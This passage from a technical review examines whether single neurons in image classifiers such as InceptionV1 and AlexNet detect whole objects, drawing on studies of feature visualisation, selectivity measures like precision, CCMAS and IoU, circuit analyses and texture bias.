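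Geirhos and colleagues then tested an unmodified InceptionV1. If a visualisation of the class "cat" explains how the network processes cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in the intermediate layers as photographs of cats do. They tested visualisations of class outputs because each output has a known target, unlike neurons in mixed5b.

They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations for each, and used only photographs that the network classified correctly. At each of 138 layers and sublayers, they measured how similar two images' activations were with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their sizes. They made three comparisons: photographs of the same class with each other, photographs of different classes with each other, and photographs with visualisations of their class. Then they rescaled the last of these against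 the other two:

normalised similarity = (visualisation − different class) ÷ (same class − different class)

A normalised similarity of 1 means that a cat visualisation resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than an unrelated photograph does. For example, if the correlations were 0.12 for the visualisation, 0.10 for different classes and 0.30 for the same class, the normalised similarity would be 0.1.

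The similarity was roughly zero throughout the first two thirds of the network. By this measure, a cat visualisation was no closer to a cat photograph than a picture of a flower or a pizza was. The similarity rose over the last third, and two other similarity measures gave the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues present the late values as a curve, without singling out mixed5b.

Geirhos and colleagues used two other collections of photographs to test whether the visualisations fared badly only because synthetic images look unusual. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for standard networks, and NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class still resembled each other much more than visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

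The late rise in similarity does little to show that visualisations of mixed5b can be trusted. Geirhos and colleagues warn that similar activations in late layers do not mean that the network processed the images along the same path. Some agreement in mixed5b also follows from the objective, whatever happens in the earlier blocks. The cat logit is a weighted sum of mixed5b's average activations, so a program that maximises it must mostly raise the activations of neurons with high cat weights, and photographs that the network classifies as cats tend to activate those neurons too.

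The experiment tested class outputs, so its result applies only indirectly to visualisations of single mixed5b neurons. It could be repeated for a single neuron by replacing the cat photographs with photographs that strongly activate that neuron. The most informative comparisons would be in blocks well before mixed5b, where agreement follows less directly from the objective. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things would need a separate comparison for each, because the photographs that activate it would not resemble each other much.

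A visualisation that passes the test can still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass, in a network trained on images where every cow stands on grass. Its visualisation could show realistic cows in a meadow and pass, but anyone who concluded that the unit detects cows would be wrong. They recommend using visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it, and always together with other methods such as dataset examples.

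### What the highest point leaves open

At best, a visualisation shows the image that activates a neuron most. Geirhos and colleagues also asked how much we can infer from that image about how the neuron responds to others.

Suppose someone knows a neuron's highest and lowest possible activations. If they guess the midpoint for every other image, they will never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, also seeing the two images that produce those extreme activations cannot guarantee a smaller error.

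The idea behind the proof can be shown with two neurons and a series of images that changes gradually from the lowest-scoring image to the highest. The first neuron stays at its minimum for the first half of the series and climbs during the second half. The other climbs during the first half and then stays at its maximum. Both have the same two extreme images and the same extreme values, but halfway through the series the first is at its minimum and the other is at its maximum.

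Two neurons could respond most strongly to the same image of a bus, even if one responds only to complete buses and the other responds almost as strongly to any row of window panes. That image therefore does not determine a neuron's sensitivity or specificity, which depend on how the neuron responds to all the images that produce weaker responses.

The theorem covers the worst case, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces such neurons. If most real neurons are not like this, people should be able to predict their responses from visualisations, and several experiments have tested whether they can.

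### What people can predict from the images

Borowski and colleagues showed participants images that strongly activate a neuron in InceptionV1 and images that activate it as little as possible. These reference images were either visualisations or photographs. Participants then saw two new photographs and tried to choose the one that also strongly activated the neuron. Guessing would be right half the time, and participants did little better without reference images.

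| Reference images | Accuracy with visualisations | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine high and nine low, 10 participants | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Nine high and nine low, 23 other participants | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| One high, the same 23 participants | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

Visualisations clearly helped, but photographs helped more, and in the first experiment people also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference. Choosing neurons for their interpretable images rather than at random also made little difference, which weakens the suspicion that published visualisations are unusually informative.

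These figures pool neurons from the whole network. The first experiment used 45 neurons, five from each of the nine blocks. The second used 80 spread across every second block, including 16 in mixed5b. Borowski and colleagues report that accuracy was reasonably high in most blocks and mostly higher with photographs. There is some tension between this accuracy and the description of the visualisations as nonsensical collages, though an image can look like nonsense and still show a colour or a texture. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer.

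Participants also rated how intuitive the visualisations were as explanations of the photographs, using one neuron each from mixed3a, mixed4b and mixed5b. The ratings varied widely between people and averaged neutral. After the second experiment, participants rated only the mixed4b neuron's images as significantly more intuitive than before.

The researchers made the choice between the two photographs easy because they wanted to measure the best possible performance. Out of 50,000 photographs ranked by how strongly they activated the neuron, the right answer came from roughly the top 110 and the wrong answer from the bottom 20. A participant who notices yellow paint and windows in the reference images will choose a school bus over a lake whether the neuron responds to the whole bus, its windows or its colour. High accuracy on this task is therefore no evidence that the neuron recognises whole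 objects. A harder version would pair the bus with a yellow taxi in front of an office block, since that photograph also contains yellow paint and windows.

Borowski and colleagues ranked photographs by each neuron's average value before the network sets negative values to zero, whereas the class scores use mixed5b's averages afterwards. If a neuron has a value of 10 in the four cells around a distant bus and −5 in the other 45, its average is about −3.8 before negative values become zero and 0.8 afterwards. A photograph with −1 in every cell would rank higher, although the neuron would contribute nothing to any class score. Galleries of photographs ranked this way can therefore miss small objects that the neuron responds to.

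Photographs that activate a neuron don't always show what it responds to. Buses usually appear with streets, for example, so a neuron activated by photographs of buses could be responding to either. *Feature Visualization* claims that optimisation can separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by asking people to predict how covering part of a photograph, such as a dog's head, would change a unit's activation.

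Participants were right 68 ± 4% of the time with visualisations and 60 ± 3% with no reference images, an average gain of only about eight percentage points. The visualisations gave no substantial advantage over simpler alternatives. This task is much closer to the configuration criterion than choosing between a bus and a lake, because a claim that a neuron needs both windows and wheels is about what happens when someone covers one of them.

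In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared nine networks in a similar large experiment. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to interpret, and the newest models seemed harder to interpret than older ones. So InceptionV1's age is no reason to expect its neurons to be unusually hard to interpret.

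Geirhos and colleagues used that experiment's data on 84 InceptionV1 units to look for a way to tell which visualisations can be trusted. They started gradient ascent from photographs that strongly activated each unit and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction from step to step. Units with smaller changes in the first few steps tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The correlation was weaker over the full 512 steps, and a second measure, the distance of the path from a straight line, was not significantly related to ease of interpretation. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

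### Making more realistic images

One response to these problems is to make synthetic images more like photographs. *VITAL* (2025) aims to make visualisations easier to understand through what its subtitle calls distribution alignment and relevant information flow. If matching the activations of synthetic images to those of real ones works throughout the network, it would address the mismatch that Geirhos and colleagues measured. Another response is to visualise combinations of neurons instead of single ones, as activation atlases do.

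More realistic visualisations can be less reliable evidence that a neuron recognises whole objects. *Feature Visualization* describes methods that search only among the outputs of an image generator trained on real pictures. Their results look the most like photographs, but it can be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. If a neuron responds only to a row of window panes, the generator may still draw a whole bus around them, because panes like these usually belonged to buses in its training pictures. The collages of mixed5b are harder to read, but they are less likely to contain this error.

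Changing the objective may also help. In *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), entrants tried to reveal trojans, hidden features deliberately planted in a network. Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximising a class logit tended to hide the trojan behind stronger features the network had learned from ordinary photographs. They replaced the logit with cosine similarity, which depends on the pattern of activations and not on their total size. Their result concerns class outputs, but a mixed5b neuron with one strong facet and several weak ones could pose the same problem.

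Because the organisers knew which features they had planted, they could score the images objectively. They asked 100 people to identify the trojan from eight options, so random guesses would be right 12.5% of the time. A similar test could show whether a visualisation method distinguishes whole objects from parts. Researchers could build one unit that responds to complete buses and another that responds to rows of window panes, visualise both, and ask people which is which.

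## How selectively single neurons respond to objects in photographs

Visualisations don't show how a neuron responds to most images, so researchers also run thousands of labelled photographs through the network and record the neuron's activation for each one. This tests sensitivity and specificity directly.

Researchers have nevertheless drawn opposite conclusions from the results. A group at MIT reported that image classifiers contain many object detectors, while a group led from Bristol, which partly studied the same neurons, reported that the classifiers' hidden layers contain none. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups measured selectivity.

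### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a collection has 100,000 photographs, 300 of which show buses. A hypothetical neuron's activation exceeds some threshold for 270 of the bus photographs and for 1,000 of the others.

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, or hit rate | buses above the threshold ÷ all buses | 270 ÷ 300 = .90 |
| False-positive rate | other photographs above the threshold ÷ all other photographs | 1,000 ÷ 99,700 = .01 |
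| Precision | buses above the threshold ÷ all photographs above the threshold | 270 ÷ 1,270 = .21 |
| Informedness | recall − false-positive rate | .90 − .01 = .89 |

The neuron's activation exceeds the threshold for 1,000 photographs without buses. These are only 1% of all the photographs without buses, but they make up 79% of the photographs above the threshold because buses are so rare.

Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share b of the collection that shows the object:

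precision = (recall × b) ÷ (recall × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b))

The proportion of photographs showing buses, b, is .003 here. If half of the photographs showed buses, a neuron with the same recall and false-positive rate would have a precision of .99. Precision figures from different collections are therefore hard to compare.

All four values change with the threshold. Maximum informedness is the highest informedness a neuron reaches at any threshold, for any class. Average precision combines the precision at every level of recall, and it equals 1 only if every photograph of a bus activates the neuron more than all the other photographs do. A simpler measure, top-60 or top-100 precision, is the share of the 60 or 100 most strongly activating photographs that show a bus. It doesn't measure where the remaining photographs of buses rank.

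Class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS), which Morcos and colleagues used in a 2018 study of removing neurons, needs no threshold:

CCMAS = (mean activation for the class − mean for all others) ÷ (mean for the class + mean for all others)

A CCMAS of 0.5 means that photographs of the class activate the neuron three times as strongly, on average, as other photographs do. A CCMAS of 0.9 means they activate it 19 times as strongly.

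CCMAS compares average activations, so a neuron can score highly for a class even if it responds to few photographs of that class. If a neuron responds to one photograph of a school bus and to no other photograph, its CCMAS for school buses is 1, the highest possible value. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, by Gale, Martin and colleagues at Bristol, reports less extreme cases in AlexNet. The hidden neuron with the highest CCMAS, .94, had a top-100 precision of only .11. Another had a CCMAS of .813 for maypoles and .808 for chainsaws, but orangutans were the most common class among the photographs that activated it most.

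### What raters saw in the top 60

The case for object detectors began with *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), which compared two AlexNet-like networks, one trained on ImageNet's objects and the other on photographs of 205 kinds of places, such as bedrooms and streets. For each neuron, the researchers showed online workers the 60 images that activated it most, cropped to the region that triggered the response. The workers named a common theme, marked the images that didn't fit it, and classified the theme as a colour, texture, surface, part, object or scene.

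Around 60% of the neurons in each layer had a precision above 75%, the cut-off that Zhou and colleagues used. In the last convolutional layer of the ImageNet network, 15 of the 256 neurons detected dogs by this standard, and several more detected parts of dogs. The places network had even more object detectors, although it was trained without object labels. Scenes consist of objects, so detecting objects helps the network recognise scenes. The ImageNet network had more part detectors. InceptionV1 was also trained on ImageNet, so there is some reason to expect its hidden layers to detect parts as well as objects.

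The workers chose each theme after seeing the images, which made high precision easier to reach than with labels fixed in advance. The neurons also responded to narrower categories than their labels described. In the places network, six neurons detected lamps, but each responded to a particular type of lamp, and nine neurons for people differed in the size of the people or in what they were doing. A neuron for desk lamps can therefore have a perfect top-60 precision for "lamp" and still miss most lamps.

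Zhou and colleagues also tested neurons from the places network as object detectors on 8,220 fully labelled photographs. Among the eight examples they show, average precision was 81% for beds, 47% for buildings, 36% for sofas and 13% for wardrobes. The bed result is impressive, but the others are far from reliable.

### How many neurons a class needs

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) pointed out in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* that a gallery of ten cats doesn't show how a neuron responds to other cats. They looked for grandmother cells, neuroscientists' term for neurons that would fire strongly for every cat, for example, and nothing else. They tested the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on objects from PASCAL, which has 20 classes. They cropped each photograph to the object, so a neuron could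 not score well just by responding to a street around a bus.

For each neuron and class, they calculated average precision from the neuron's highest activation anywhere in the crop. Only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, had neurons that came close to being grandmother cells. For most classes, even the best neuron's precision fell sharply at modest recall.

Agrawal and colleagues then asked how many neurons a linear classifier needs to recognise each class. They ranked the neurons by their weights in a classifier that used all 256, and trained new classifiers on the top one, two, three, five and so on.

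| Class | Neurons for half of full performance | Neurons for 90% of full performance |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bus | 10 | 40 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

A bus classifier needed about ten neurons to reach even half of full performance, so no single neuron came close to identifying buses alone. The contrast between people and sofas also suggests that an average over classes would be misleading, because some objects may have a nearly dedicated neuron in a layer where most objects do not.

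High activations may not carry most of the information either. When the researchers replaced every positive response in this layer with 1 and all others with 0, a classifier's mean average precision on whole PASCAL photographs fell only from 65.6% to 60.8%. The pattern of which neurons were active was nearly enough to match the original performance. A gallery of the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly leaves out the weaker responses that also contribute to this pattern.

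### Comparing activations with outlines

Human raters are slow, and they choose their own labels. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the process with Broden, a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. The concepts include objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours.

For each neuron, the method sets a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, over all positions in all images. It enlarges the neuron's grid of activations to the size of the image and marks the area above the threshold. Then it compares this area with the outline of every concept, using a score called intersection over union:

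IoU = pixels in both the marked area and the concept ÷ pixels in either

The method calculates intersection over union (IoU) from pixel totals for the whole collection. It assigns each neuron the concept with the highest IoU and counts the neuron as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

An IoU of .04 is a low bar. If the marked area and the concept are equally large, only about 8% of the marked area lies on the concept. But the fixed 0.5% threshold also keeps even excellent neurons from scoring close to 1. If buses fill 2% of all pixels, a neuron that marks 0.5%, all of it on buses, has an IoU of at most .25. If buses fill 0.1%, at least four fifths of the marked area must lie on something else, and the IoU is at most .2. The score is therefore a poor guide to how often a neuron is wrong.

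Because there were 1,197 concepts to choose from, some neurons could match one by chance. Bau and colleagues tested this on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on places. They applied a random rotation, which replaced each neuron with a weighted combination of all 256 but preserved the layer's information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, even though the method had just as many concepts to choose from, so chance alone does not explain the original matches. Raters also accepted 71% of the automatic labels for this layer as descriptions of the top image patches, compared with 91% of the labels written by people.

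These results show that single neurons can be related to objects in a way that random combinations of neurons usually aren't. Gale and colleagues wanted to know whether any neuron recognises an object reliably, and the results don't show that.

### A neuron for monarch butterflies

Gale and colleagues ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They analysed 5,210 neurons in its last three hidden layers: the convolutional layer conv5 and the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7.

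None of these neurons responded more strongly to every member of a class than to any non-member. Bowers and colleagues had found neurons that did in small recurrent networks trained to remember several words at once. Gale and colleagues favour the explanation that a network storing several words together may need dedicated neurons to keep them from blending, whereas AlexNet handles one image at a time. They concede that the networks' different sizes could also be responsible.

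Many of AlexNet's neurons looked extremely selective by the more popular measures. In fc7, 14 had a top-60 precision above .9 and 1,487 had a CCMAS above .9. Recall at perfect precision is a stricter measure, and no neuron scored higher on it than fc7.255, which responds to monarch butterflies. This neuron had a precision of .97, but only 8% of the monarch photographs activated it more strongly than any photograph of another class.

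Another monarch neuron, fc6.1199, is their main example. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 showed monarchs, a precision of .98. But the collection contained 1,241 monarchs, so the recall at that threshold was only .05. Monarchs appeared over the whole range of activations, and 72 of them did not activate the neuron at all. They reported that more than 99% of the photographs above the threshold with the highest informedness (.82) were false alarms.

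The neurons also ranked differently depending on the measure. Precision correlated with CCMAS at .38, and maximum informedness correlated at only .10 to .15 with precision, CCMAS and recall at 95% precision. The most selective neurons by one measure are therefore a rather different set from the most selective by another. Gale and colleagues concluded that networks of this kind "do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers".

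### Why 99% false alarms is less damning than it sounds

The explanation in the text shows that the reported 99% false-alarm rate is the share of photographs above the threshold that do not show monarchs, or 1 minus precision. The paper instead defines the false-alarm rate as the share of non-members above the threshold, which is the false-positive rate. The 99% can't be a false-positive rate, because the neuron with the highest informedness, another monarch neuron, scored .91. Since recall can't exceed 1, its false-positive rate can't exceed .09. The accepted manuscript of *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* labels the plot of these values "false alarm proportion", which is a better name.

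That share is bound to be high because monarchs make up only 0.17% of the photographs. A neuron that fired for every monarch and for 10% of the other photographs would produce about 72,000 false alarms, or 98% of the photographs above its threshold. Even if it fired for every monarch, it would need a false-positive rate under 0.17% to keep false alarms below half.

The 99% figure is slightly too high for the neuron that scored .91, even as a share of the photographs above the threshold. With 1,241 monarchs and a false-positive rate of at most .09, that share cannot exceed about 98.1%. The published numbers are therefore slightly inconsistent, though this changes little in the argument.

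The choice of threshold matters more. Informedness gives recall and the false-positive rate equal weight, however rare the class is. Lowering the threshold to include another 1% of the monarch photographs (about 12) improves the score as long as it adds less than 1% of the other photographs (about 7,200). Precision depends heavily on the base rate, so it is a poor measure of the neuron when the threshold was chosen without regard to the base rate.

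The recall of .05 is also a poor argument against calling fc6.1199 a monarch neuron. Only 60 photographs can pass a top-60 threshold, so even a perfect monarch neuron would have had 60 hits out of the 1,241 monarch photographs, one more than fc6.1199 had.

The result for recall at perfect precision is more serious. This measure is harsh, because a single mislabelled photograph among those that activate a neuron most can ruin its score, but Gale and colleagues found a similar pattern when they allowed 5% false alarms. The 72 monarchs that did not activate fc6.1199 at all also count against it. But 94% of the monarchs activated it at least slightly, while about 83% of all the photographs did not activate it, so it is clearly related to monarchs even though it is not a complete object recogniser.

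The paper also suggests a less strict definition of an object detector, which requires a neuron to have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms at some threshold. Recall and precision must therefore both be above .5 at that threshold. This is a sensible minimum, but the AlexNet figures quoted above don't show whether any neuron meets it, because recall at 95% precision is too strict a test and precision at maximum informedness is measured at the wrong threshold.

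### Comparing neurons with class scores

To judge whether a recall of .08 at perfect precision is poor, we should compare it with the score of the logit for the same class, because training pushes that logit, unlike any hidden neuron, to respond only to monarchs.

Even a logit may not separate the classes perfectly. Suppose a blurred photograph of a monarch gets a logit of 12 for "monarch" and 9 for the next-highest class, while a sharp photograph of another butterfly gets 14 for "monarch" and 16 for its own class. The network classifies both correctly because it compares logits within one photograph. But recall and precision depend on comparing the monarch logit across photographs, and the other butterfly has the higher one. A network can therefore classify every photograph correctly even if its logits fail the same test that all the hidden neurons failed.

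Gale and colleagues provide part of this baseline by listing two AlexNet outputs with a top-100 precision of 1.0 and a CCMAS of .99. The highest top-100 precision was .77 in conv5, .95 in fc6 and .97 in fc7, so the best fully connected neurons came close to the outputs on this measure. They do not report the outputs' recall at perfect precision alongside these scores, which is the comparison most needed to support their conclusion.

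The experiment on feature visualisations includes the baseline. It used an image generator to make 100 images for each of 3,299 neurons and outputs, and five or six people judged each set. They said whether the images had a concrete object, animal or place in common, not just a colour, shape or texture.

| Layer of AlexNet | "Yes" answers | Neurons or outputs with at least 80% "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
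| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% |
| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% |

The method produced no widely recognised object for about four in ten outputs, even though each output stands for a class. So a hidden neuron without a recognisable image could still be selective. But the gap between 59% and 4% is too large to attribute to the method alone.

When people recognised an object in the images for a hidden neuron, the object often didn't match the neuron's response to photographs. Everyone who judged conv5.183 said they saw dogs. The photograph that activated this neuron most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest CCMAS was "monitor". The objects that people named for conv5 neurons matched the class of the most activating photograph only 34% of the time, compared with 95% for output neurons.

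### Bus neurons in GoogLeNet

The evidence closest to mixed5b concerns buses. Network Dissection had labelled 25 neurons in inception4e (mixed4e in Lucid's naming) as bus detectors, in a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. Gale and colleagues tested them on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 from the three bus classes, and counted the buses among each neuron's top 100. Five of the neurons show how widely the results varied:

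| Neuron in inception4e | IoU for buses | Top-100 precision | CCMAS | Mean activation, buses | Mean activation, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 494 | .11 | .00 | .52 | 72.5 | 22.8 |
| 828 | .10 | .45 | .72 | 109.4 | 17.6 |
| 582 | .08 | .58 | .70 | 125.7 | 22.0 |
| 498 | .07 | .52 | .66 | 73.5 | 15.0 |
| 469 | .06 | .00 | .41 | 34.7 | 14.6 |

Neuron 494 had the highest IoU of the 25 neurons. On average, it responded about three times as strongly to buses as to other photographs, but none of the 100 photographs that activated it most showed a bus. It may detect something that buses share with many other things. Eight of the 25 neurons, including 494, had no buses in their top 100.

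The collection has 300 photographs of buses, so a perfect bus neuron would have had buses in all of its top 100. The best, neuron 582, had 58, a shortfall that the base rate does not explain. But 58 is still about 190 times as many as chance would give, so the neuron is strongly related to buses. To meet the milder definition of a detector, it would need a threshold that admits more than 150 of the 300 buses and fewer other photographs than buses. Precision usually falls further down the ranking, so it probably fails, though perhaps not by much.

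Some of the false alarms may be photographs that do contain a bus. ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so a photograph with a bus in it can be labelled "traffic light". Others may show trams or vans, which would suggest that the neuron responds to large, boxy vehicles in general. Looking at the other 42 photographs in neuron 582's top 100 would show whether they contain buses, similar vehicles, or something unrelated that the neuron responds to, such as rows of windows.

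Gale and colleagues may also have missed neurons with higher precision for buses. Of the 832 neurons in Inception4e, they tested only those that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors, and IoU was a poor guide to precision even among those. Buses may also be a poor test case, since they needed ten neurons in Agrawal and colleagues' AlexNet, compared with two for cats.

A copy of GoogLeNet trained on places had 17 bus neurons in the same block, and the best of them had a top-100 precision of .41. VGG-16, also trained on places, had seven bus neurons, and the best of them reached .53.

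### From inception4e to the last block

Little has been published on the selectivity of single neurons after inception4e, which is two blocks before mixed5b. Bau and colleagues' Network Dissection website shows three neurons from inception_5b, the paper's name for mixed5b. Two match trains, with IoUs of .145 and .143, and one matches dogs, with an IoU of .108. If the marked area and the object are equally large, an IoU of .145 means that about a quarter of the marked area lies on trains.

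These neurons come from a GoogLeNet trained on 365 kinds of places, so they are not the neurons in the ImageNet network. The website also shows seven neurons from inception4e of the same GoogLeNet, and one of them matches dogs much better, with an IoU of .203. By this measure, the last block has no obvious advantage.

IoU may understate how selective neurons in the last block are, though. Each cell of the block's 7×7 grid covers 32 pixels of the image in each direction, twice as many as a cell in inception4e, so the marked area follows outlines less closely. A cell away from the train can also respond to it, which would lower the neuron's IoU even if the neuron fired for every train and nothing else. Top-100 precision and recall avoid this problem because they don't depend on where in the photograph the neuron responds.

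Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, compared layers by the number of distinct concepts that had at least one detector. GoogLeNet had more than AlexNet but fewer than VGG, DenseNet and ResNet. They report using the last convolutional layer of each network, which would be mixed5b in GoogLeNet, but the GoogLeNet neurons they discuss individually are from inception4e. The count measures the variety of concepts in a layer, not how well any neuron detects one.

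Selectivity tends to increase with depth in AlexNet. Agrawal and colleagues found that neurons became more class-selective from the first layer to the seventh, and Gale and colleagues found that the highest top-100 precision in a layer also rose from conv5 to fc7. If InceptionV1 follows the same pattern, the best bus neuron in mixed5b should have a precision above .58.

AlexNet's fc7 is the closest counterpart to mixed5b by position, since both feed the class scores directly. The photographs that most strongly activate the best monarch neurons in fc7 are almost all of monarchs, but these neurons still respond less to most monarchs than to some photograph of something else. Mixed5b has only 1,024 neurons for 1,000 classes, compared with 4,096 in fc7, which leaves less room for neurons devoted to a single class. Its neurons are therefore probably less selective for single ImageNet classes than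 the monarch neurons in fc7 suggest. The comparison is less informative for broader kinds of object, such as buses or dogs, because Gale and colleagues scored AlexNet's neurons one class at a time.

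## Whole objects, or parts, textures and backgrounds

A mixed5b neuron that is highly selective for buses might still be responding to windows, paint or roads. To find out, researchers have to trace how earlier neurons produce the activation, or alter the photographs so that these things no longer appear together.

### A car from windows and wheels

The clearest published case of InceptionV1 assembling an object from its parts is neuron 4c:447, in mixed4c. In announcing Microscope, its online collection of neuron visualisations, OpenAI describes this neuron as a car detector that combines a wheel detector (4b:373) with a window detector (4b:237). OpenAI offers this as an example of a claim that others could check using Microscope.

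Olah and colleagues used the weights to work out how the car neuron combines its inputs. A small grid of weights connects two neurons in neighbouring blocks, with one weight for each position under the filter. Where a 1×1 layer compresses the input first, the researchers multiply the two sets of weights together, ignoring the step in between that sets negative values to zero. Wheels raise the car neuron's activation when they are at the bottom of the grid, and windows raise it when they are at the top.

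Such weights favour windows above wheels, but one part alone may still be enough to activate the neuron. Suppose, with invented numbers, that windows at the top add 3, wheels at the bottom add 3, and either of them in the wrong half subtracts 1. A car then gives 6, and an upside-down car gives −2, which becomes zero. Windows alone at the top give 3. If the neuron also has a bias of −4, the car gives 2 and the windows alone give nothing. Whether 4c:447 requires both parts therefore depends on its bias and how strongly the earlier neurons respond, as well as the pattern of its weights. Vans and buses also have windows above wheels, so responding to that arrangement would not be enough to make it a car neuron.

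InceptionV1's dog-head circuit is more elaborate and spans three layers. It has two mirrored sets of neurons, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each set inhibits the other through negative weights. Neurons that respond to a head with a neck are excited by the head only when it is on the correct side. Later neurons combine the two sets and respond to heads facing either way, which Olah and colleagues call "unioning over cases". A neuron could therefore respond to an object from several angles and still be sensitive to how its parts are arranged. Olah and colleagues add that eyes, fur and other parts also influence the later head neurons without going through the left- and right-facing sets, so loose parts may still activate those neurons to some extent.

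### Is 4b:409 a dog-head neuron?

The photographs that most activate neuron 4b:409 show dog heads. In his slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah asks how we know that the neuron isn't a snout detector with a large receptive field, or a detector for a kind of fur found only on heads.

Olah bases his answer on feature visualisation. The synthesised image combines snout, eyes and fur in an overall structure, which he takes to be "something more like a dog head". This is good evidence that the neuron doesn't respond only to snouts, because eyes would add little to the activation of a neuron that did. It is weaker evidence about arrangement, because it doesn't show how far the activation would fall if the eyes were below the snout. Olah and colleagues believe that another neuron detects dogs in any pose, but they describe the geometry of its visualisation as "not possible". An arrangement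 that no dog has can evidently activate that neuron very strongly.

Altered images would test 4b:409 more directly. Researchers could cover the eyes, move the snout, or show a patch of fur from the head with no features on it. Olah and colleagues also suggest using a 3D model to produce dog heads at different angles.

### From the middle layers to mixed5b

The car and dog-head circuits show that training on ImageNet can produce neurons in InceptionV1 that depend on how parts are arranged. Neurons in mixed5b could in principle detect such arrangements in larger objects, because a 5×5 filter there spans cells that cover 160 pixels of the image's 224-pixel width, compared with 80 in mixed4c.

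But the examples are a poor guide to how common such neurons are in mixed5b. Olah says the Circuits project understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with the best coverage in the early layers. The published circuits therefore come from the part of the network that people could already interpret. The car example also shows that a clean detector in one block may be absent from the next.

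Mixed5b also has a different role from mixed4c, because its activations have to separate 1,000 classes. A neuron that recognises whole dogs helps to distinguish a husky from a bus but does little to distinguish a husky from other breeds, which have the same basic arrangement of parts. Coat colour and texture may be more useful for that. Training may therefore use some of mixed5b's neurons for surface details, even if earlier blocks already detect whole dogs.

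### Classifying without the whole shape

In 2018 and 2019, several experiments suggested that ImageNet classifiers make little use of the overall shape of objects. One of them, reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), tested four networks, including GoogLeNet. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. They combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 textures, all from 16 categories, into 1,280 images. They used only original images that all four networks classified correctly.

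People and networks then assigned each image to one of the 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 31.2% for GoogLeNet (a copy from the Caffe Model Zoo), 42.9% for AlexNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted so that texture no longer predicted the class, its share rose to 81%. The network's reliance on texture therefore came more from the training photographs than from its design.

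Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built classifiers called BagNets that cannot use overall shape. A BagNet computes class scores separately for small patches of the image and averages them, so the positions of the patches make no difference. With 33×33-pixel patches, a BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6%, slightly below InceptionV1's 89.5%. With 17×17-pixel patches it still reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. The BagNets often recognised a tench by fingers in front of a greenish background, much like the hands that Hohman and colleagues found in InceptionV1.

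A network can thus do well on ImageNet without recognising whole objects. That removes one reason to expect whole-object neurons in mixed5b, but it doesn't show that InceptionV1 works like a BagNet, because InceptionV1's receptive fields are much larger. Brendel and Bethge did find some similarity to BagNets in VGG-16, whose accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when they scrambled photographs to destroy the overall shape but keep local patterns.

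In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), Baker, Lu and colleagues tried to separate overall shape from local contours. VGG-19 had the right class among its top five for 20 of 40 black silhouettes, so it was using contours of some kind. The researchers then rearranged the parts of six silhouettes that it had recognised, including a camel and a violin, and the right class stayed in the top five for five of them. People who saw the rearranged silhouettes for one second named 23% of them, compared with 97% of other, intact silhouettes. When the researchers instead gave the six silhouettes a sawtooth edge, the network failed but people had no difficulty.

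Six silhouettes are a very small sample, and the top-five criterion hides part of the effect. On average, VGG-19 gave the right class 2.26 times as much probability before the rearrangement as after it, so the arrangement evidently made some difference, though much less than it did for people.

### What later work changed

These results are now disputed, especially the emphasis on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that texture fills the background of the conflict images, so the texture class covers more area than the shape class. The textures also contain pieces of contour. People answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

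Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead, and measured how much of the original accuracy remained:

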